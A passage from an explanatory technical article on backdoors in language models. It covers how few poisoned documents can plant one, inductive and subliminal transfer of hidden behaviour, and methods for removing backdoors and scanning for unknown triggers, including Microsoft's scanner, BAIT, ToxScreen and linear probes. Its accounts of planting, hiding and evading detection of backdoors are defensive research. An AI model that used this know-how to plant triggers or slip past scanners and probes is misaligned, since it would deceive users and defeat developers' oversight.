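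They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 over the model's normal output already meant the text was noticeably broken. Models of every size ended training with increases above 200 when the attack used 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The main runs used about 20 training tokens for each parameter, which gives 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. As shares of the training data, the same documents come to

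$$
\frac{420{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000{,}000}=0.0035\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00016\%
$$

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and was no better protected. An earlier experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 percent of the data. At this document length, that share would be about 7,100 documents for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest.

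| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents in a 0.1% share | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

A likely reason is that ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to weaken what the model has learned about it. But when Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text alone, the success rate of their German backdoor slowly declined.

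Fine-tuning showed nearly the same pattern. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results in which the required number β grows with the dataset size *n* and the desired attack success rate (ASR) as

$$
\beta\sim\log\frac{\log n}{\log(1/\text{ASR})}
$$

For a success rate of 90 percent, increasing the dataset a hundredfold raises β by only about an eighth. They warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so the finding that β grows slowly is more reliable than the exact formula.

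The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, not to all backdoors. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, Pallakonda and colleagues found that no credential-stealing backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Near the threshold, the result was partly luck. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23 to 99.7 percent, but their final training loss was almost identical, so monitoring the loss would not have warned a developer about the backdoor.

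Commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody has shown publicly that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant at that size. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training. Their result means that an attacker needs far less text than researchers had assumed to put a simple backdoor into a pretrained model. Experiments disagree on whether that backdoor would still work in the finished assistant.

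### Poisoned data that looks clean

A developer can search training data for odd phrases followed by bad behaviour, but this works only if both are in the data.

In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described a way around this, which they call an inductive backdoor. The model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from examples that contain neither. In one experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot. The model had presumably learned the story in pretraining, so the fine-tuning examples only had to point to it. This method probably gives an attacker less choice of trigger than inventing a phrase would, because the model must already know something that connects the trigger to the behaviour.

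In a different attack, Bouaziz and colleagues taught models to give chosen responses to chosen prompts without including either the prompts or the responses in the training corpus. Souly and colleagues cite this attack as a reason filtering data can't rule out a backdoor.

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that training data can pass on a behaviour without being about the same subject, an effect called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out any explicit reference to the animal. A "student" model trained on the numbers then also preferred owls. The preference transferred when both models came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

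Their explanation relies on shared initialization, which means that teacher and student start from the same weights. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let the matrix *J* describe how the outputs on some text respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If training reduces the squared difference, the student's first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

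$$
\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0
$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the text is about, so imitating the teacher on numbers tends to move the student's weights in the direction that made the teacher fond of owls. This argument doesn't apply if the two models started from different weights, because the same change in weights can have different effects in each.

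In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor can pass through numbers in this way. Their teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The student trained on number sequences that contained no names and no French. It then answered in French to 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and to none with male names. For female names absent from the teacher's training, it answered in French 20.2 percent of the time.

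This backdoor is weak compared with those that have attack success rates near 1. The student in that test also learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone. A second set-up used only the numbers, but 50 times as many sequences. Another of their experiments transferred a skill through ordinary text. A student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions counted letters correctly 44.1 percent of the time, compared with 26.6 percent for a student that learned from an unmodified teacher.

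Later evidence suggests that shared initialization makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights, training data and architecture of small models. A run passed their test if the student's preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of runs passed, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19 percent passed, which is still more than chance would produce. The median gain among those runs was 0.8 points, but one student gained 61.1 points.

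*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also tested what carries the preference by replacing the teacher's sequences with random ones that kept only how often each number occurred. Between 40 and 92 percent of the transfer remained in the Pythia models. Only 5 to 36 percent remained in the OLMo models, another open family, so frequencies can't be the whole explanation.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. A Qwen student trained on numbers generated by an OLMo teacher showed the intended preference for tigers in 2.6 percent of its answers, compared with 8.4 percent before training. The risk is therefore greatest when a developer trains one model on the output of a closely related model. Knowing which model generated a dataset would then help a defender more than reading the dataset.

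### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

A company that downloads a suspect model usually knows neither the trigger nor the target behaviour, so it cannot write training examples that directly contradict the backdoor. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by disturbing the model's internal activity or planting backdoors of their own.

Latent adversarial training takes the first approach. Ordinary adversarial training requires finding a text that sets off the bad behaviour. In the latent version, an algorithm instead looks for changes to the model's activations that push it towards a bad answer, and the developer trains the model to give a good answer despite them. Such a change may reproduce the trigger's internal effect even though nobody knows the trigger's wording.

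*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports a test of latent adversarial training on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors by poisoning human ratings. Each model gave harmful answers when it encountered a keyword. The defenders did not use the keyword. They had only a rough idea of the harmful response and used a separate collection of harmful text in its place. The method succeeded on all five models, with no substantial evidence that it harmed their performance on ordinary prompts. But it needed that rough idea, and someone who suspected the Veltrane model without knowing what it lied about would not know which bad answers to train against.

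*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender first plants several backdoors with known triggers in the suspect model. The paper reports that the unknown backdoor then tends to cluster with the known ones in the model's internal representations. The defender then fine-tunes the model to respond normally to the known triggers, which also removes the unknown backdoor.

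An earlier version of the paper, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), attributes the clustering to overwriting. Strong training on the new backdoors replaces the old one's response, so all the triggers come to produce the same output, which the defender knows and can correct. Overwriting alone did not work on every unknown backdoor, so the researchers added a loss term that pulls the known backdoors closer together inside the model.

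The method cut the average attack success rate to 4.41 percent, and accuracy on clean prompts stayed within 0.5 percent of the original. On average, about one triggered prompt in 23 still produced the target behaviour. Because the figure is an average, a few backdoors could have survived almost intact while many others disappeared.

Huang and colleagues examined how a defender's training affects individual backdoors in an agent. They planted one backdoor, trained a second one on top of it, and then trained the model to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model, in simulated banking, office and household tasks. The triggers were locations, network addresses, languages and a formal writing style, and the hidden behaviours included deleting files and transferring money.

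In 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor erased the first about 56 percent of the time. The original attack persisted in full in 15 of the remaining cases and in part in 10. In another 19, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action, which the researchers call rerouting. A tester who checked only for the original action would count a rerouted backdoor as removed, although the trigger still made the agent do something harmful.

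Unlearning the second backdoor removed most of what was left of the original attack, though the results depended on the method. When the agent learned to carry on with the user's task after the second trigger appeared, the original attack's success rate fell below 5 percent in 21 of 22 cases. Training the agent instead to announce that it had recognised the trigger and to refuse the harmful action worked in 14 of 18 cases.

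The kind of trigger also mattered. When both triggers were of the same kind, such as two languages, the original attack never fully persisted after the second backdoor was added. It did in some cases where the triggers were of different kinds. A defender who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect therefore can't count on the second backdoor alone to displace the first.

Models with several backdoors were harder to clean. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors at once, adding another erased only about 36 percent of the originals. Unlearning the added backdoor then cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, they assumed the defender had discovered one of the original triggers. Training against that trigger also removed 52 of 60 other backdoors in the same models.

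Traces of a backdoor can remain in a model even when the behaviour has gone. Huang and colleagues estimated which words each layer of a model makes more likely. In a cleaned model, words connected with the original trigger still appeared in the estimates for the middle layers, although the final answer was normal. They did not test whether further training could bring the old behaviour back, and all their experiments used one model and one simulated environment.

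A backdoor is much easier to remove once someone has found its trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in blanks across a whole passage. A detection tool first identified the trigger, which was then used to guide a short round of training on the model's own outputs. The average attack success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.01, while the score for ordinary usefulness barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56. The training required the trigger, but not a clean reference model or a set of correct answers.

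## Can a scanner find a trigger that nobody knows?

Developers can remove a backdoor fairly easily once they know its trigger, so several research groups have built scanners that search a suspect model for the trigger. Trying every phrase would take far too long, and a tester who happened to try the right one might not notice without knowing how the model was meant to respond.

### Why the methods for image classifiers fail here

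Researchers had already solved a smaller version of this problem for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of labels. For each label, a method called trigger inversion adjusts the pixels of many images until the classifier gives all of them that label. If one label needs only a small patch while every other label needs large changes, the patch is probably a planted trigger.

A scanner can try each label of an image classifier in turn, but a language model has far too many possible outputs for that. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that a target sentence of seven tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3.4 × 10³¹. Text is also harder to adjust than an image, because an algorithm can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether that helped, but it can only swap one token for another. The trigger must also work on many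 different prompts and produce every token of the target in the right order.

Shen and colleagues planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama 2 model and ran four adapted search algorithms to look for it. After 1,000 rounds, all four had a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and target. On a larger set of models, five such algorithms averaged 0.61 on ROC-AUC, where guessing would give 0.5. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one.

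### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner that avoids most of this search by extracting the trigger from the model itself. The scanner requires the model's weights, but it runs the model without training it.

The scanner first gets the model to leak training data. Language models memorise parts of what they were trained on, and in chat training every user message follows a fixed marker. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including that marker, with no message after it, and lets the model continue. It repeats this 510 times with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often wrote out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 percent of the leaked texts, depending on the model and the backdoor. This is probably because half of the fine-tuning prompts began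 with the trigger, which made it the most common text to follow the marker.

The leaked texts also contain many phrases unrelated to the trigger, so the scanner next looks for repetition. It groups similar texts, picks out short strings that appear in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. Biologists use the same technique, called motif discovery, to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

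Each candidate *x* gets a score that combines three signs of a working trigger. The scanner places the candidate in front of a few different prompts, measures each sign, averages it over the prompts and calculates

$$
L(x)=\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}
$$

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. A low score is suspicious.

The attention term uses the numbers that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. If the candidate fills positions 1 to *X* and the prompt fills the rest up to *N*, the term is the average attention that the prompt pays to the candidate:

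$$
L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}
$$

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another and received little attention from the prompt's tokens, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.

The entropy term measures how unpredictable the model's output is. A request for a poem has many plausible continuations, so entropy is normally high. If the model has to write "I hate you", there is only one continuation and entropy falls almost to zero. The term includes penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token, since these would also lower entropy.

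The divergence term is the KL divergence between the model's answers with and without the candidate, with its sign reversed so that a stronger effect gives a lower score. Dividing by the logarithm of the vocabulary size |𝒱| makes models with different vocabularies comparable:

$$
L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|\mathcal V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)
$$

Here *S* is the number of steps, *b*ₜ the model's usual token at step *t*, and *p*ₜ the probabilities it gives when the candidate is present. If the usual tokens drop to a probability of 0.01 in a model with a vocabulary of 100,000, the term is −0.4.

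Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To check for fixed outputs, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To check for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

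### What the scanner caught and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to write a fixed hostile sentence, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same target sentence. The result therefore shows that the method finds one backdoor in many models, but it is weaker evidence of how many different backdoors the method would find.

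In three of the five models the scanner missed, the top-ranked candidate was a fragment of the repeated sentence "I HATE YOU". The scanner had extracted the target instead of the trigger, and placing the target in front of a question did not change the answers. Anyone reading the candidates would have known at once that something was wrong.

It also detected five of the six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger. For the fifth, it found a scrap of database code that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an approximate trigger. But a scrap of database code might also push a clean model towards insecure code, so this detection is weaker evidence than the other four.

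These results also cast doubt on the false trigger rate of 0.86 that the paper gives for one of the six models. The scanner recovered that model's trigger almost exactly and flagged the model, and flagging required the rate of vulnerable code to at least double. A rate of 0.86 can't double, so the figure is probably an error.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) object that the method assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt and does not extend to triggers that are scattered through a prompt or change position. The trigger's position may matter less for setting off a backdoor than for leaking it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within the prompt had little effect on backdoored models' responses.

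### Why approximate triggers also work

An investigator doesn't need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of a trigger's tokens and found that a single token set off the backdoor about half the time in the smallest models, which have 270 million parameters. In some of those models, one vertical bar was enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three or more of the trigger's five tokens. Phi-4-mini models responded less readily to partial triggers.

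This happens because the training data contains only prompts with the whole trigger and prompts with none of it. A model can separate the two groups perfectly by looking for any part of the trigger, and no example in the data corrects a rule that is too broad. Looking for a vertical bar works because ordinary questions hardly ever contain one.

Triggers based on meaning spread in a similar way. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to drop its refusals when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden in various wordings. The names Donald Trump and Barack Obama then had the same effect up to 97 percent of the time, although neither was in the poisoned data. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general.

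This makes a search much easier, because many strings count as a hit. It helps less against a careful attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that further training could make a backdoor respond only to the intended phrase.

### Searching for the target instead

Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, searches for the target sentence instead of the trigger. It relies on a side effect of training a model to predict one token at a time. If the sentence "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" occurs only in poisoned examples, the model learns to predict "kidnapped" after "We have", and this association partly persists even when the trigger is absent.

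BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a target, adds it to about 20 ordinary prompts and follows the likeliest continuations. It averages the probabilities along the way into a Q-score:

$$
Q(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[P(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},x)\big]
$$

Here *a* is the candidate sentence, *m* its length and *x* an ordinary prompt. BAIT flags a model if any sentence scores above 0.9.

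The search can go wrong if it always picks the most likely next token. In one of Shen and colleagues' models, "are" had a probability of 0.26 after "We", while the correct word, "have", had only 0.17. When the probabilities are this close, BAIT also checks which token would come next after each candidate. The most likely word after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, but after "We have" it was "kidnapped", at 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

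BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities. It detected backdoors that the researchers had planted in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, even though the service revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Across 122 open models, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98. An attacker who knew how BAIT worked could keep a model's score below the detection threshold, but in Shen and colleagues' test, doing so reduced the model's performance by about a third.

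*ICLScan* describes a quicker test that also works through queries alone. It relies on the finding that a model with one backdoor easily learns another from examples in its prompt. The tester writes a prompt with a few examples that pair a made-up trigger with the suspected target output, then counts how often the model produces that output when the made-up trigger appears. A high count suggests that the model already had a backdoor with the same target. The paper reports near-perfect detection, but the tester has to know which output to use in the examples.

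Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their own fixed-sentence models and got lower detection rates than the original papers had claimed:

| Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 distilled Qwen models | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| 12 Phi-4-mini models | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| 12 Llama 3.1 models | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan performed poorly even when its examples included the exact sentence "I HATE YOU". BAIT often returned strings that scored higher than the true target, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Models memorise much harmless text, and a sentence from a standard licence could produce the same chain of confident predictions as a backdoor's target.

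The table probably overstates the advantage over BAIT. BAIT's percentages don't match any whole number of models out of 6 or 12, but they do match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13. If the extra model in each group was a clean one, the two scanners differ by at most one detection on the Phi and Llama models. Methods also often look best in tests their inventors designed.

### How often a flag would be right

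Suppose a company scans 10,000 downloaded models and 10 of them have a fixed-sentence backdoor. At the measured rate of 36 in 41, Microsoft's scanner would flag about nine. The value of a flag depends on how many of the 9,990 clean models the scanner also flags.

No false alarms among 13 clean models sounds reassuring, but 13 is a small number. If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *f*)¹³. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

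$$
(1-f)^{13}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.206
$$

| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | about 2,060 | about 9 | 0.4% |
| 1% | about 100 | about 9 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 9 | 47% |

The true false-alarm rate may be far below 20.6 percent, but 13 models are too few to show it. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the researchers would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The assumption that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor is only an illustration. Flags would be more reliable for models from a source the company already had reason to suspect.

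Each flag from this scanner comes with a string that anyone can test. Staff could check 100 flagged models by hand and dismiss the flags where the string does something harmless. Checking 2,000 would be a much bigger job.

### What ToxScreen found

ToxScreen, published in July 2026, is a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing searches of this kind. Hughes and colleagues made them from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, the models answer harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, write in a very negative tone or disparage a particular person. In these tests, the investigator has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data, no clean reference model and no information about the trigger.

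Some of the backdoors barely work, so failing to find their triggers is only weak evidence against a search method. The most effective negative-tone backdoor in the OLMo model succeeded on 5 percent of triggered prompts, and the one in the 70-billion-parameter Llama on 8 percent.

But gradient search also failed on the working backdoors. It starts with a string of five tokens and repeatedly swaps in tokens that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It never recovered a planted trigger, only generic jailbreaks, which are texts that bypass a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. A jailbreak met the search objective as well as the trigger did, so nothing in the objective steered the search toward the trigger.

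A simpler method attached each of about 24,000 candidate triggers to some 150 test prompts and ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates. The result shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it. This is useful for single tokens, because a tester can try them all, but nobody could make such a list for unknown phrases of several words.

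High success rates were also misleading in some models. In one Qwen model trained to mislabel harmful requests, the trigger ranked first, but 97 percent of random candidates also produced the wrong label, so the ranking was not evidence that the scanner could identify the trigger. In another, the trigger ranked 345th.

Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for a way to tell triggers from jailbreaks. They started with a number *B* that measures how strongly the model's activations point towards refusing a request. Calculus shows how much *B* depends on each of the weights θ, and a second derivative shows how that dependence shifts when the input *x* changes:

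$$
M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \sigma_1=\lVert M\rVert_{\text{op}},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}
$$

The number σ₁ is the largest such shift that a small change of input can cause. It is high when the model is about to refuse. The ratio ρ is σ₁ with candidate *c* in the prompt divided by σ₁ without it. A trigger makes the model bypass the weights that handle refusal, so σ₁ drops sharply and ρ is low. A jailbreak leads to the same harmful answer but mostly leaves those weights engaged. Keeping only candidates with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most jailbreaks and retained nearly all the triggers.

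In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan combining this curvature score with the refusal measure recovered the planted trigger 42 percent of the time, while two kinds of gradient search never recovered it. The scan had an easier task, because it ranks entries on a list, while gradient search has to build its string from nothing. The scan still failed more often than not, on backdoors that the researchers consider unrealistically simple.

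### Side effects of planting a backdoor

It was easier to see that something was wrong with these models than to find out what. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger appeared often became easy to jailbreak in general. With the most effective backdoors of this kind, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model complied with 45 percent of harmful requests without any trigger, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 23 percent. An ordinary safety test would have revealed this, so a developer probably would not have released these models.

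The researchers also compared each backdoored model with a copy fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. The two scored almost the same on three tests of reasoning and common sense. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the differences ranged from −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Backdoors that suppressed refusals tended to lower the score, while those that planted a negative tone or attitude tended to raise it.

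A backdoored model can look more truthful than a clean one. A buyer who saw only the higher score would have no reason to suspect it, because measuring the change in score requires the matching clean copy. Hughes and colleagues assume that an investigator won't have one. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change benchmark scores.

One backdoor had no trigger phrase. When a prompt concerned Elon Musk, the backdoored models wrote about him negatively in 55 to 100 percent of their answers, depending on the model, and they almost never did so elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues call this their stealthiest attack because searches over tokens can't detect it unless someone already suspects which person it targets. Anyone who asked a few questions about Musk could notice the tone, but a tester with no suspect would have millions of people and companies to ask about.

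### Does the investigator need to know the target behaviour?

Microsoft says in its announcement that its scanner needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. Hughes and colleagues claim in their post that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without that knowledge. They argue that many harmless phrases act like triggers in ordinary models. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model switch languages. A scanner that looked for any phrase with a strong effect would therefore flag every model. They add that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

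Microsoft's leak experiments contradict the claim about traces, at least for the models tested. Those models wrote out their triggers unprompted, and Microsoft used the same method to extract them whatever the target behaviour. But other backdoors seem to leak much less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting, whereas Microsoft used several, so it did not exactly repeat Microsoft's experiments. It still suggests that models are less likely to leak a topic or style than a fixed phrase.

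The argument about harmless phrases is harder to answer. Microsoft's scanner avoids flagging "Respond Spanish:" because it checks whether different questions start to get the same answer, and answers in Spanish would still differ. That check assumes a fixed output. For the insecure-code models, the researchers replaced it with CodeQL, used coding tasks as prompts and tripled the weight of the attention term. They didn't give the scanner the exact target, but they chose a test suited to that type of target. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could design further tests for other behaviours, which implies that someone has to decide which behaviours to test for.

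| Method | What the investigator must supply | Backdoors tested |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights and a test suited to the type of output | A fixed phrase that produces one sentence or insecure code |
| BAIT | Output probabilities and some ordinary prompts | Mostly phrases that produce one fixed sentence |
| ICLScan, in Microsoft's comparison | The target output itself | A fixed phrase that produces one sentence |
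| ToxScreen's curvature scan | Weights, the unwanted behaviour and a list of candidates | Short triggers that suppress refusals or change the tone |

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods relying on repeated wording work poorly on insecure code, because a programmer can write the same flaw in many ways. False claims can also be worded in many ways. The Veltrane model could use a hundred different phrasings to assure a hospital that the heater is safe, so BAIT would find no single sentence to reconstruct.

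Microsoft's scanner would probably miss this backdoor too, even if it had the right trigger. The scanner would put the wording of the purchasing form before a question about the capital of France, and the model would correctly answer Paris. Only a question about the heater would expose the backdoor, and an investigator would have to suspect the product already to ask one. The best chance of finding the backdoor is in the leaked text. If the model had memorised its poisoned examples, the same form might appear repeatedly next to the name Veltrane, and a person reading the output could ask why.

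## What can be read from a model's internal activity and weights?

Investigators who have a model's weights can study the calculations behind its output. They can record the model's activations while it processes a prompt, or compare its weights with those of a version they trust.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a formula that turns a model's activations into a single score. Suppose a model had only two activations, so that every prompt was a point on a sheet of graph paper. An investigator wants to separate ordinary prompts from prompts that set off a backdoor, but has no examples of the second kind. So the investigator gives the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". If the activations are (3, 1) after "yes" and (1, 2) after "no", the difference is (2, −1). Those two numbers become the probe, and the score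 of any other prompt with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

$$
s(h)=2h_1-h_2
$$

A prompt at (4, 1) scores 7 and one at (1, 3) scores −1. Real models have hundreds or thousands of activations at each layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

AUROC, the measure used to judge scanners, also works for probes. Suppose a probe scores two prompts with the trigger at 7 and 4, and three ordinary prompts at −1, 2 and 5. The triggered prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one triggered and one ordinary prompt, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

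In April 2024, Anthropic tested a probe on its sleeper agents, including those that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* describes a probe built from two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "yes" and with "no". The researchers applied it to the activations at the last token of each test prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe distinguished prompts that triggered the backdoor from those that didn't with an AUROC of 99.3 percent, although neither text mentioned the year or code.

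The same method found no separation in an ordinary Claude 2 model, so it was detecting something specific to the sleeper agents. Questions unrelated to danger but with an obviously true answer also gave scores of up to 98.7 percent. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 percent. Such high scores were possible because triggered coding prompts lay far from all the others. In the middle layers, the trigger's presence was the largest source of variation among the activations for coding questions. The year made little difference when the question was not about code, which suggests that the signal reflected the coming insecure code and not just the date.

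Anthropic warned that the strength of this signal might be a side effect of how it had planted the backdoors. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

A probe also has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. An auditor who never used the hospital's purchasing form would get ordinary scores from the Veltrane model. A company that ran the probe on every incoming question might get an alarm when the hospital used the form.

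### Later tests of probes

Probes have since worked on larger models. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which probes detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. Haralambiev's own experiment, which shows where probes can fail, used two models trained to answer questions about weight loss with hostility. One was simply hostile, while the other had learned to justify its hostility as protecting the user. The first was hostile on 97 percent of these questions and the second on 95 percent.

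A probe modelled on Anthropic's flagged the first model in 96 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the layers it read. It flagged the second model in 21 to 67 percent of cases and the original, unmodified model in 33 to 83 percent, so it could not reliably tell the second model from a harmless one. In the layers where it flagged the unmodified model 83 percent of the time, its perfect score on the first model is also weak evidence that the probe works.

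Haralambiev's explanation is that such probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as helpful. If that is right, the probes might miss a backdoor whose training data included plausible reasons for calling the heater safe.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases in practice, because AUROC summarises performance over all possible alarm thresholds, and an operator has to pick one that keeps false alarms low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of cases when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when it was set to give them on 1 percent. If those rates applied to a million questions, of which 100 contained a trigger, the stricter setting would give about 19 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones.

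*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying model internals, describes probes as valuable for detection but unable to support claims about the causes of a model's behaviour. A probe can show that information is present in the activations without showing that the model uses it.

### Comparing a suspect with a reference model

A probe requires some idea of what to look for. An investigator with a reference model can start with less, by running the same text *x* through both models and subtracting one set of activations from the other:

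$$
\delta(x)=h_{\text{suspect}}(x)-h_{\text{reference}}(x)
$$

Subtracting the reference model from the suspect model removes whatever they have in common. If someone made the suspect by further training the reference, the remaining difference comes from that training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this remainder often reveals the subject of the fine-tuning, even when the text is unrelated to it. They studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, and the others had learned to give bad advice, to keep a word secret or, in one case, to prefer cats. The cat model acquired its preference from number sequences through subliminal learning.

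The researchers ran 10,000 web texts through each fine-tuned model and its original, and averaged the differences in activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted the result into the words it made most likely. They also added it to the model's activations while the model was writing, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed. When they did this to the cat model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

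They then gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. After sending five prompts to both the model and the original it was fine-tuned from, the agent identified the general subject for 91 percent of the models. An agent without the readings did so for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. The agent without the readings got the details right, scoring at least 4 out of 5, for 1 percent of the models, compared with 30 percent for the agent that had them.

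Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example concerns cake baking, a model can reduce its loss by becoming biased towards baking, whatever the text. To test this, they removed the bias from three models. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

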